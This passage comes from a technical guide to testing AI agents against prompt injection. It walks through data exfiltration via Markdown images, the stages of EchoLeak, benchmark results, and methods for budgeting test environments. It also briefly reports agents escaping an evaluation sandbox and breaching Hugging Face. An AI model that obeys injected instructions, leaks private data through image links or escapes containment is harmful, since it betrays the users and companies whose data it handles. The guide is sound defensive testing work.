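A file can also mislead an agent without hiding anything. In Li's example, a spreadsheet cell contains 1,000,000, but its number format divides by a thousand, so Excel displays $1,000. Widely used extractors return 1,000,000. This attack misled all four chat assistants tested, and three of the four coding agents, in at least nine of ten trials. An injection detector won't catch it because the file contains no instruction. Removing invisible text doesn't help much either, since most of the mismatches in *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026), another study of Office files, leave both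 the displayed and the extracted value in the file.

Coding agents are harder to test because they often write their own script to open a file, so the parser can change between runs. The tester has to run the real agent and save what each script returned.

Emails and web pages need the same care. Many emails contain an HTML version and a plain-text version, and nothing forces the two to match. The clerk's mail program may display one while the agent reads the other. HTML comments can also hide text from the clerk, because they remain in a page's source but don't appear on the displayed page, as *CrackedPDFs* (2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks.

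Some systems give the model an image of each page instead of extracted text. Hidden text then never reaches the model, and the model is also less likely to obey instructions in the visible text. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, gave ten models the same injected instructions as text and as images. In their test with uploaded documents, switching from text to images reduced the attack success rate from 75% to 0% for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100% to 64% for Grok 4.3. Stronger attacks, including some developed for images, had a worst-case success rate of 17.8% against GPT-5.4 mini when it read images, compared with 100% when it read text. A plain-text mock will therefore usually overstate the danger for a system that reads page images, by an amount that varies between models.

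### Replies that send data out

An attack can also use the agent's reply to steal data. Many chat clients display Markdown, a text-formatting notation that can include web images. To display an image, the client requests it from a server, which can log the request. Suppose an injected note makes the shop's agent add an image from the attacker's server to its reply, with the street name from order 4418 in the image's web address. When the clerk's browser loads the image, it sends the street name to the attacker, without the clerk clicking anything or the agent calling a tool. Rules that block the agent's network connections don't prevent this, because the request comes from the clerk's browser.

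The outcome depends on the client, so a test without one can be wrong in two ways. Counting only harmful tool calls gives a false negative, and counting every reply that contains such a link gives a false positive whenever the deployed client refuses to load the image.

Johann Rehberger and Roman Samoilenko independently found this weakness in ChatGPT in spring 2023, according to SecurityWeek. Samoilenko's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* demonstrated it with text that a user copies from a malicious website and pastes into the chat. ChatGPT's reply then included a transparent one-pixel image whose address contained data from the conversation. The attack sometimes failed because the model's output varied, and passwords were much harder to steal than the user's earlier messages.

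Companies fixed the problem at different stages. Anthropic required users to click before Claude's client would load an image, as the security blog Embrace The Red reported in *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*. Microsoft seems to have added a space to the reply in its Azure AI Playground so that the client no longer recognized the image, according to the blog's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground*.

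In December 2023, OpenAI added a check that ran before ChatGPT's web app displayed an image. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* found that the check still allowed some images from an outside server, enough to leak short text one character at a time. It also found that the iPhone app didn't have the check. Because the same reply could be blocked in a browser but leak data on a phone, a company that offers several clients has to test each one.

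### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a later attack of the same kind, targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails, files and chats to answer employees' questions. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

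Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the finders' own account. The attack had to pass five stages:

| Stage | Normal function | How the attack got through |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Blocks emails with instructions for the model | The email seemed to address its human recipient |
| Search | Finds passages that match the employee's question | A long email covered many topics, so it matched many questions |
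| Model | Answers the question | It put private data from its input into an image address |
| Link filter | Removes links to outside sites | It missed a less common way of writing the link |
| Browser's allow-list | Loads images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft service fetched the outside address itself |

Any of these stages could have stopped the attack, but the rules for loading images and the services on the browser's allow-list determined whether the theft needed the employee's help. After getting past the link filter, the researchers could steal data if the employee clicked a link. Loading an image would have removed the need for a click, but the allow-list blocked images from the attacker's server. The researchers then found an approved SharePoint service that would pass the request on, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams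 service did the same without an invitation.

A mock that gave the model the email and inspected its reply would have revealed the model's weakness, but would not have shown whether data could leave. A mock browser with a copy of the allow-list would have blocked an attack that the real system let through, unless it also copied what the Teams service did with an address. This attack calls for a live run because only Microsoft has the real services.

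Ravia doesn't report how often the attack worked, so the disclosure shows that it was possible but not how reliable it was. Aim Labs also developed a product to prevent such attacks, which gave it a reason to stress the danger. Microsoft said that no customers were affected.

In June 2026, Varonis, another security company, disclosed *SearchLeak* (2026), a timing-dependent attack on the same product. It starts when an employee clicks a link containing instructions for Copilot. Microsoft's sanitizer made images in a reply harmless, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the reply as it arrived and requested an image in it before the sanitizer ran. An approved Bing service then passed the request to the attacker's server. A test that inspected only the finished reply would have found harmless text. Microsoft has since fixed this flaw too.

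The Hacker News (2026), citing research by Permiso Security, reported a related problem in ChatGPT, whose client automatically loaded images from web pages that the assistant had just summarized. Three years after the first reports, testers still can't assume that a widely used client handles images safely.

### How channels differ in LivePI

The channel through which an attack arrives can matter as much as the file format. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, tested the agent OpenClaw on a real virtual machine with test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The attacker's goals included forwarding private emails, switching off the firewall and transferring money. The researchers ran 169 attacks on each of five models, and attack success ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%:

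| Model | Group chat (15 attacks) | Email (50) | Local document (50) | Code repository (4) | Online tutorial (50) | All channels (169) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2% | 0% | 50% | 0% | **10.7%** |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 6% | 12% | 100% | 0% | **16.6%** |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 20% | 34% | 100% | 0% | **27.2%** |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 6% | 50% | 100% | 0% | **27.8%** |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 12% | 30% | 100% | 20% | **29.6%** |

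The totals depend heavily on the mix of channels. Of Claude Opus 4.6's 18 failures, 15 were in group chats. If the five channels counted equally, the range would be 30–52%. A company should therefore use the figures for its agent's channels rather than the total.

The group-chat result probably has more to do with the harness than with the models. OpenClaw's default setting lets anyone in a group give it instructions, and its prompt template labels their messages as coming from the user. Emails and files are labeled as tool results. Zhao and colleagues consider the user label one of the main causes, but they didn't repeat the attacks with a different one. The group-chat attacks were also worded as direct requests to the agent, while the other text attacks used ten disguises, such as a fake approval record. Sending the same text through both channels, with and without the user label, would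 separate the effect of the label from that of the wording. This test would require OpenClaw's real message-handling code and template, but it could use a mock of WhatsApp.

The code-repository figures come from only four attacks per model. Four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate as low as 47% (at 95% confidence), so the results show a serious weakness but not how common it is. These attacks also differed from the others because the malicious code ran when the agent installed or loaded a package, so the model didn't have to follow an injected instruction. Their success depends on the sandbox and on whatever determines which packages the agent may install.

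The user's request also varied. With the local document, the user asked the agent to complete every item on a to-do list that contained the attack. With email, the user only asked it to check and answer recent messages. This difference may partly explain the higher rates for documents.

LivePI uses live accounts and produces real side effects, but its content is less realistic. The local document is one plain text file, so the result provides no evidence about PDF or Office parsers. Zhao and colleagues also didn't run the attacks in a mock environment, so the study can't show how much the live setup changed the results.

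### What the DecodingTrust Agent Platform copies

Replicas can let researchers test agents on more outside services without using live accounts. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built more than 50 environments in 14 domains, including finance, travel, medicine and customer service. The environments include copies of Gmail, Slack, PayPal and Salesforce.

Each environment has its own database and reproduces the main functions that agents use. The researchers copied the original services' screens and matched their HTML structure, which matters for agents that read a page's code instead of viewing the page. For agents that use tools, the researchers copied tool names, descriptions, and input and return formats from official MCP servers, or from widely used community versions where no official one existed. The environments run in containers, and testers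 can reset them to any saved state.

Chen and colleagues say that this close match makes the results transfer to the real services. But the paper's main text reports no measurement of the match, such as sending the same calls to Gmail and to the replica and comparing the responses. Two services can return the same fields with different text in them. For example, a replica could return an email's hidden text where Gmail's tool would remove it, or lack the spam filter that would have stopped the message.

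For the services that matter most, a tester can check whether a replica returns the same text as the real service. With Gmail, for example, they can send 50 varied messages to a test account and to the replica, read them with the same tool calls, and compare the results. The messages should include hidden text, long threads, attachments and unusual characters. If the results differ only in dates and message IDs, the replica is good enough for those formats.

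The success rate of the platform's 1,998 indirect attacks ranged from 17.7% to 55.7% across eight combinations of harness and model. The researchers kept attacks that had already worked on another agent, so these rates don't estimate ordinary risk and are more useful for comparisons within the benchmark. With GPT-5.2, 46.7% of the attacks succeeded in OpenAI's harness and 35.6% in OpenClaw. As with AgentDojo, the harness affects the result, however accurate the copies of the services are.

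### What has to be real

For the shop's email agent, the test needs the deployed versions of these parts, with their settings:

- the parser for each file type
- the sanitizer, length limits, chunking and search
- the prompt template, including the labels for different sources
- the model
- the output filter and every client, with its rules for loading images

The senders, customers, orders and message text can be synthetic. The tester can usually put messages straight into a test mailbox, but should send them through the real mail service if its spam filter or link rewriting might affect the attack. The attacker's server can be any server the tester owns.

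The synthetic text needs realistic length and variety because the search compares the attack with everything else in the mailbox. A filler email that just repeats one sentence could also reveal to the model that it is being tested.

### Checking that the attack arrived

Saving the model's input shows whether the attack reached the model, but not where a missing attack was lost. To find out, the tester can put marked text in many parts of a file and look for it in the extractor's output, much as Li did.

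1. **Mark each location.** Put a different canary in the visible text, the hidden text, the comments and the image descriptions. In long files, add canaries near the beginning, middle and end.
2. **Save the text after every stage.** This includes the output of the parser, the sanitizer and the search, as well as the model's complete input.
3. **Look for the whole instruction as well as the canary.** A length limit can cut a sentence in half, and a parser can put its words in the wrong order.
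4. **Watch the client from the start of the reply.** The tester's server should log every image request, including those sent before the reply is complete.

For an attack that uses an image link, the results have these meanings:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The canary is in the file but not in the parser's output | The parser dropped the text, so the run is no evidence about the model |
| It is in the parser's output but not in the model's input | The sanitizer, length limit or search removed it |
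| The instruction is in the model's input, but the reply has no link | The model resisted or failed to carry it out |
| The model wrote the link, but no request reached the server | The output filter, the client or its allow-list stopped the leak |
| The server received the private data | The attack worked |

If the search didn't return the text, the tester should repeat the run with other questions. EchoLeak's long email worked because it matched many different questions.

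Hosted services often hide the model's input. Liu and Ming's test files can help identify the parser because different parsers extract different text from them. The tester uploads one, asks the model what the file says and compares the answer with the known outputs of common parsers. The tester can then run the most likely parser locally to see how it handles other files. This method can only identify parsers that the tester has already tried. The model may also leave text out of its answer, so a missing canary doesn't prove that the parser dropped it.

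### Choosing formats without copying private data

A test that uses only plain text or tidy PDFs will miss problems in the files customers send. The tester can find out what those files are like without collecting anyone's messages. A script inside the company's mail system can tally file types, page counts, the programs that created the files, and features such as hidden columns, comments and image descriptions. It should report only totals, never names, file names or text, and it should combine rare categories, because a file type that only one customer uses could identify that customer.

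The tester then creates new files with the same features and invented content. Making them with the programs customers use is better than using a single PDF library, because even a change of font can affect what the parser extracts.

These counts show what honest customers send, but an attacker can choose any format the system accepts. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* measured how often ordinary Office files contain constructions that could mislead an extractor. Sixteen were rare, including hidden sheets and number formats that change the displayed value. Five others, including hidden columns and image descriptions, occurred in 2.75–16.5% of files.

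Tests should include attack files that use rare features, no matter how seldom customers use those features, and the company may be able to send files that contain them to a person for review. For common features, the tests also need many harmless files, because a filter that rejected every spreadsheet with a hidden column would stop attacks but turn away many honest customers.

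## Dividing the environment-building budget

A working login service, a second tenant and a set of temporary accounts each take days to build, and few testers have time for all of them. The planning starts with a list of the vulnerability classes that could affect the agent, the component that decides each one, and the cheapest environment that contains that component:

| Vulnerability class | Deciding component | Cheapest adequate environment | What a negative result means |
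|---|---|---|---|
| Following injected instructions | Model, with the input the deployed harness would assemble | Mock tools | The model resisted these attacks in these places, if it read them |
| Careless tool use | Model | Mock tools with known right answers | The agent made no such mistake on these tasks |
| Memory poisoning | Memory software and model | Mock tools, the deployed memory software and a well-filled store | The agent didn't save, retrieve or obey these entries |
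| Credentials, sandboxes and network rules | Machine and platform settings | Container with the deployed settings, or a live run if the tester can't copy the platform | These attacks fail under this configuration, from this attacker's account |
| Authorization | Login service, code that passes on identity, tool server and policy | Those parts real, a script in place of the model, and mocks behind the last check | The system refuses these calls, but permitted calls can still do harm |
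| Tenant boundaries | Credential, query filters, search index, cache, memory and job queue | The provider's real storage with a few small tenants | No leak by these routes, with this amount of data and traffic |
| Content formats | Parser, sanitizer, prompt template and client | Those parts real, with invented files and messages | The attack doesn't get through in these files and clients |
| Unknown flaws | Unknown | Faithful copy of the system, open to any attack | Very little |

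Some rows can be skipped immediately. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes an automated attack framework that first checks what the agent can do. If the agent has no retrieval tool, for instance, it sends at most one light probe for attacks through retrieved documents. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends also working out who would attack the system and how, because testers of ordinary networks have long had to choose their targets this way. A company that runs its own agent for its own staff can usually skip the tenant row, and an agent that can't run commands needs much less work on sandboxes.

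### Gain per day of building

For each remaining row, the tester can estimate how much expected loss a realistic environment would prevent for each day spent building it:

gain per day = chance the flaw exists × added chance of detection × loss ÷ build days

The added chance of detection is the chance that the realistic test finds the flaw, minus the chance that a mock finds it. If a live run would find 90% of credential flaws and the existing mock finds 20%, the added chance is 0.7. The added chance is close to zero whenever the mock already contains the deciding component, however serious the flaw. The loss is the harm to the company if an attacker uses the flaw, measured on any scale where twice the number is twice as bad. The formula assumes that the company fixes what the test finds.

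Published figures can inform these guesses but rarely settle them. In the comparison by Isbarov and colleagues, AgentDojo missed 71% of the working attacks. This supports guessing that a realistic environment adds a lot to the chance of detecting runtime credential vulnerabilities, although 71% is probably too high for an average agent.

Build days vary widely. Chen and colleagues report that the DecodingTrust platform, which has about 50 service replicas and 6,682 tasks, took 17 people about 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus about $120,000 in API credits. That is roughly 320 hours per replica, although the total includes writing the tasks and checking the attacks.

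By comparison, mock tests are easier to produce in large numbers. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 112 scenarios by hand and had a language model write 960 more, which gave them 25,728 test runs on 12 models. Language models also built the simulated tools, played the attacker and judged the results. This method is good for running many tests of a model's behaviour, but not for testing access rules.

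### An invented 20-day budget

Suppose the provider that rents support agents to the bicycle shop and the bookshop has 20 working days to build test environments. The numbers below are invented, and losses are in units of €10,000.

| Environment | Chance of flaw | Added detection | Loss | Build days | Gain per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live run for runtime credentials | 0.2 | 0.7 | 8 | 3 | **0.37** |
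| Real authorization checks | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8 | 5 | **0.34** |
| Real parsers and clients for content formats | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | **0.20** |
| Real storage with several tenants | 0.1 | 0.65 | 20 | 8 | **0.16** |
| Faithful copy of the system for naive injection | 0.5 | 0.05 | 3 | 6 | **0.01** |

The top four environments take exactly 20 days to build and prevent an expected loss of 4.9 units, or €49,000. The faithful copy gets none of the budget. Naive injection is the most likely flaw in the table, but mock tools already show whether the model follows a plainly worded note, so copying the rest of the system adds very little.

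Tenant leaks would cause by far the largest loss, but they rank fourth because the flaw is less likely and the test environment takes the longest to build. A provider that ranked its work by loss alone would build the tenant environment first. If it had only eight days, it would prevent 1.3 units of expected loss, compared with 2.8 units if it built both the credential and authorization tests instead.

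### When the guesses are wrong

The difference between 0.37 and 0.34 is too small to be meaningful. If each of a row's four guesses is typically off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the result is typically off by a factor of four. It is more useful to check which decisions stay the same when the guesses change.

The case for leaving out the faithful copy doesn't depend on the exact estimates. The copy's gain per day would have to be 13 times higher to match even the tenant setup, and raising the chance of the flaw from 50% to 100% only doubles it. The tenant setup's rank is much less certain. It overtakes content formats if the chance of a tenant flaw is just over 12% instead of 10%, and it ranks first at 23%. A day spent reading the provider's database queries could easily change the estimate that much, so it may be worth more than a day of building.

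Building the environments in order can also waste time, because a half-built environment may be useless. A tester with 16 days would build the first three in 12, and the remaining four days aren't enough for the tenant setup. If the tester builds the tenant setup instead of content formats, the work takes all 16 days and prevents 4.1 units of loss rather than 3.6.

The larger correction comes from sharing one setup between the tenant and authorization tests. The tenant setup already needs the real login, tool server and ownership records, which are most of what an authorization test needs. If adding the roles and approval cases takes one more day, the two tests take 9 days together instead of 13, and their joint gain is (1.68 + 1.3) ÷ 9 = 0.33 per day. The tenant test then ranks above the content-format test, and a provider with only 12 days should build the credential test and the shared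 setup. All four classes now take 16 days, which fits within the full budget of 20.

The formula is little help in deciding how to use the four spare days. An open-ended search for unknown flaws would be a good use of them, since much of the real system is already running, but nobody can sensibly estimate the chance of a flaw they haven't thought of. A company that wants such a search probably has to set aside a fixed share of its budget for it before doing the calculation.

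### Letting mocks choose the attacks

Realistic environments are slow to build and run, so testers may want to try every attack in a mock first and repeat only the successful ones in the realistic environment. Skipping the failed attacks is safe if each mock component is at least as helpful to the attacker as the real one it replaces. A mock payment service that approves every refund meets this condition. If the model never attempts a fraudster's refund in hundreds of runs with that mock, a stricter payment service won't make the attack work, so the tester can leave that attack out of the realistic test. This holds only if the model gets the same input as in deployment and isn't acting cautiously because the mock looks like a test.

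Screening fails when the mock lacks something the attack needs. In the GitHub comparison, screening with AgentDojo would have discarded 10 of the 14 working attacks, and InjecAgent or ToolEmu would have discarded all 14.

Testers of self-driving cars have the same problem with fast, crude simulators and slow, detailed ones. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both kinds. The fast simulators caught only 11% of the detailed simulator's failures for one driving system and 25% for the other. Fewer than one in ten of the failures they reported recurred in the detailed simulator. Although the fast and detailed simulators agreed on 62–79% of scenarios, rerunning only the reported failures in the detailed simulator would have missed most of the failures it could find.

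Searches did better with a classifier trained on the paired runs to predict where the two simulators would agree. The fast simulator then ran only scenarios where agreement seemed likely. In searches of equal length, this found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer detailed runs. The classifier accounts for only part of the improvement, because using it found just 17–22% more failures than choosing a simulator at random.

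The prediction method may not carry over to agents. A driving scenario consists of a few numbers, such as the car's speed and the pedestrian's distance, and similar numbers tend to give similar results, but attacks on agents have no such scale. The check that Sorokin and colleagues made afterwards is more useful for agent testers. They took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator and ran them in the detailed one. In two of the test setups, 20% and 16% of these scenarios failed.

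An agent tester can audit a mock in the same way, by rerunning a random sample of the cases it marked safe in the realistic environment. A small sample is often enough to reveal that the mock is missing attacks. AgentDojo marked 57 of the GitHub combinations safe, but ten of those worked live. A random sample of ten would have had an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If the audit finds a working attack, the tester should work out what the mock lacked and stop using it to screen that class of attack until the missing feature is added.

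### Spending by irreversibility

A rival rule is to spend the most on tools whose actions can't be undone. tianpan.co's *Simulation Environments for Agent Testing* recommends light mocks for search and other read-only tools, simple stores that reset between runs for drafts and similar data, and detailed fakes for sending emails or taking payments. These fakes check their inputs, enforce the right order of calls and record everything, but never carry out the action. The post estimates that most agents have only three to six such tools, so the work stays small.

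This rule has several advantages. It prevents a test from sending 4,000 real emails. Irreversible actions often cause large losses, so the rule also roughly follows the loss in the formula. And it doesn't require guessing probabilities.

For security testing, though, this rule gives too little priority to the read-only tools through which attacks arrive. The shop's order look-up changes nothing, but it returns the fraudster's checkout note and, without a tenant filter, the bookshop's orders too. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's assistant, the agent only had to read an email and write a reply. Reading can also do irreversible harm, because another company's customer data can't be taken back once the wrong person has seen it. Content formats and tenant leaks mostly involve reading, so a tester who followed the rule literally would use only light mocks for both and, in the invented example,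 lose 2.1 of the 4.9 units.

A detailed fake of a payment tool may also add less than it seems to. A simple mock would show an attempted fraudulent refund too, and even the detailed fake doesn't contain the payment company's own rules.

The post is about accidents during ordinary development, where a bad search result does little harm and nobody is planting text in the database. Its rule is a good way to identify which actions a test must never carry out for real, but the deciding component is a better guide to which parts of the environment should be realistic.

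### Cheaper partial realism

Testers can often get much of the benefit of a full environment by making small repairs to a mock. In the invented example, suppose that spending half a day putting a canary token in the mock's files, where the real platform saves its token, raises the chance of detecting a credential flaw by 0.3. The gain is 0.2 × 0.3 × 8 ÷ 0.5 = 0.96 per day, more than twice that of any environment in the table. The live run then adds only 0.4 to the chance of detection instead of 0.7, so its gain falls from 0.37 to 0.21 per day. It helps to list such repairs as separate rows before committing to anything large.

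**Intercepting real tools.** MiDojo, an open-source testing framework that the software company Red Hat published in August 2026, places a layer of fake tools between a deployed agent and its real tools. Each fake tool can forward the agent's call to the real tool, insert an attack into the response, record the call without carrying it out, or combine these. The tester could let the shop's agent look up real test orders, add a fraudulent note to one of them before the agent sees it, and record the refund request without sending it to the payment service. Pandraju, Maniloff and colleagues explain in *MiDojo* that the tester chooses which parts of the environment are real and which are staged, and that the framework can score an attack by its effects as well as by the agent's reply.

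MiDojo also checks that each attack reached the agent. If the agent never read the poisoned data, the framework marks the result "not applicable" instead of counting it as a pass. For example, if three of 40 runs end in a successful attack, the success rate is 7.5%, but it rises to 12% after excluding 15 runs in which the agent never saw the attack. Those 15 runs are still worth reporting because they show how often the attack fails to reach the agent. Chen and colleagues' attack generator uses the same distinction to choose its next attempt. It moves the text if the agent didn't see it and rewords it if the agent refused.

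Interception happens between the agent and its tools, so it can bypass parts of the real system. An attack inserted into a tool's response skips the mail server, spam filter and parser that a real message would have to pass. A captured refund never reaches the payment service, so that service's checks don't run. A forwarded call reaches the service but can do real damage. Red Hat's announcement doesn't compare this method with fully live attacks, so it is unclear how many working attacks interception would miss.

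**Shadow mode.** *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends shadow mode, in which the agent works on real inputs but software blocks every change it tries to make. This gives testers realistic documents and messages at almost no building cost. Recordings of the sessions can also become later test cases. Few ordinary messages contain attacks, so shadow mode is mainly useful for finding careless mistakes and learning what real inputs look like. Blocking the agent's changes also cuts short any attack whose second step depends on the first succeeding. The recordings contain real customers' data, so they need the same protection as the originals.

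**Temporary real accounts.** If a platform lets anyone open an account, the tester can run the test on the platform itself using temporary accounts. The tester needs at least two, one for the victim and one with only the attacker's rights. Isbarov and colleagues ran their tests in temporary GitHub repositories and paid for the runs themselves. Their most expensive attack, which was designed to run up the owner's bill, cost between $0.32 and $1.11 per run in model charges and took four minutes of machine time. At that rate, 300 runs would cost at most about $333 and take 20 hours of machine time, so most of the expense of a live test is in setting it up.

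A mock is accurate only until the real service changes. To check that it still matches, the tester can regularly send a short list of calls to both the mock and a test account on the real service, then compare the responses. The list should include calls the service should refuse, because people who build mocks tend to copy the successful responses carefully but invent the error messages. If the responses differ, every "safe" result since the last match is in doubt for attacks that depend on the difference.

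### How many runs

A negative result is only as good as the number of attempts behind it. If an attack succeeds with probability p each time, the chance of seeing no success in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. It is good for about 20 or more runs and too pessimistic for fewer.

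| Runs without a success | Highest compatible rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

The 43% that Isbarov and colleagues give for five runs comes from a slightly different interval.

The number of runs should depend on what determines whether the attack succeeds. A model can give different answers to the same input, so tests of the model need many runs. An access rule normally gives the same result every time, so a script usually needs to send only one forbidden call to test it. Faults that depend on timing, such as those caused by two tenants' requests overlapping, are an exception and need many attempts.

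Repeating one attack text 300 times also gives little evidence about other wordings. To check this, Isbarov and colleagues had a language model write ten new versions of each of two attacks, then tried every version in both the instruction file and the description of the proposed code change. All 20 versions worked in the file and failed in the description, as the originals had. They used only one model and one workflow, but the check took just 40 runs and made the original results much more convincing. Testers with a fixed number of runs should spread them over several wordings.

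A tester who only needs to know whether a flaw exists can stop at the first successful attack. *Securing the AI Agent* describes a system that works this way. It starts with simple requests, moves to disguised ones only after a refusal, and ends the search for a type of flaw once it has confirmed one case. Stopping this early saves a lot of money, but it means the results can't be used as success rates.

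### Upkeep and containment

An environment keeps costing money after it is built. According to the tianpan.co post, the closer a copy is to the real system, the more work it takes to fill it with data, undo every side effect between runs and stop software updates from silently changing the results. People will also start to skip the tests if a full set takes 45 minutes and the team releases new versions several times a day.

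The budget formula can also help decide how often to repeat a test. Suppose that repeating the credential test takes half a day and that there is a 2% chance each month that an update has introduced a new flaw. A monthly repeat gains 0.02 × 0.7 × 8 ÷ 0.5 = 0.22 per day, about as much as building the content-format test. A weekly repeat gains only about 0.06 per day. Repeating the test whenever the platform, the harness or the model changes is better still, because new flaws are most likely to appear then.

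A smaller set of tests can keep these repeats affordable. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), a paper on agents that search for security flaws, suggests using past runs to choose the subset that best reproduces the full set's results within a cost limit, such as 40% of the full cost. Because the subset is chosen to match past results, it may miss a new kind of flaw that only the omitted tests would reveal, so the full set should still be run occasionally.

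The build days should also include time for containment. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) later reported that AI labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

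The tianpan.co post compares two ways of containing an agent. The tester can leave the agent on ordinary infrastructure and replace only the dangerous tools, which is quick but fails if somebody forgets one. Or the tester can put the whole agent in a sealed environment with no real credentials and send every call through a gateway that forwards, fakes or records it. The sealed environment is worth the extra days for tests with hostile input, because an attacker's text may lead the agent to use a tool that nobody thought was dangerous.

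A sealed environment that blocks all outgoing traffic can spoil a test, because an attempt to steal data will fail even if the deployed network would have let it through. Testers should allow connections to one server they control, which stands in for the attacker's, and apply the deployed network's rules to those connections. Test accounts should also have spending limits, invented contacts and credentials that work nowhere else.

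### What a test report must state

Of the 45 benchmarks and related resources that Li and colleagues surveyed, 26 didn't give the number of tasks or tools. They propose a minimum standard for new benchmarks that covers the attacker's assumed powers, the agent's authority, the realism of the environment, performance on ordinary tasks, and results from repeated runs with confidence intervals. They also want authors to explain how they checked any language model used as a judge.

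Their standard asks for one realism category for each benchmark, which is too coarse for a test that mixes real and mock components. A report on an agent's security should state:

- **The attacker.** Who they are, what they can write to and which account the tester used to play them.
- **Each component.** Whether it was real, copied, mocked or missing, with its version and settings.
- **Fixed conditions.** Any step that the test made certain or impossible, such as a mock that approves every refund.
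- **The counts.** How many runs there were, in how many the attack reached the model, how often the model attempted the action and how often the action succeeded.
- **The limits on the rate.** For zero successes, the highest rate compatible with that number of runs.
- **The control runs.** How often the agent did its ordinary job, with and without the attack.
- **Scoring.** Whether a script or a language model decided the result, and who checked it.
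- **Signs of suspicion.** How often the agent mentioned that it might be in a test.
- **Cost and date.** The time and money each run took, and which changes would make the result out of date.

The wording of a negative result also matters. Isbarov and colleagues write that a failed attack in their results means only that the named attack did not succeed, not that the workflow is secure. Some of their results may be out of date, because the companies received the details before publication and could have changed their products since.

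An entry for the shop might read like this, with invented numbers. On 10 November, a tester playing a customer without staff access placed a refund request in a checkout note, using 12 different wordings. The model, harness and prompt template were the deployed versions. The order database and payment service were mocks, and the payment service approved everything. The note reached the model in 270 of 300 runs, and the model never attempted the refund, so the true rate of attempts when the note reaches the model is probably below 1.1%. The agent answered the customer's question in 262 of those 270 runs and mentioned in six that it might be in a test. The test did not cover PDF attachments, notes longer than 500 characters, or whether the real payment service would have refused the refund.
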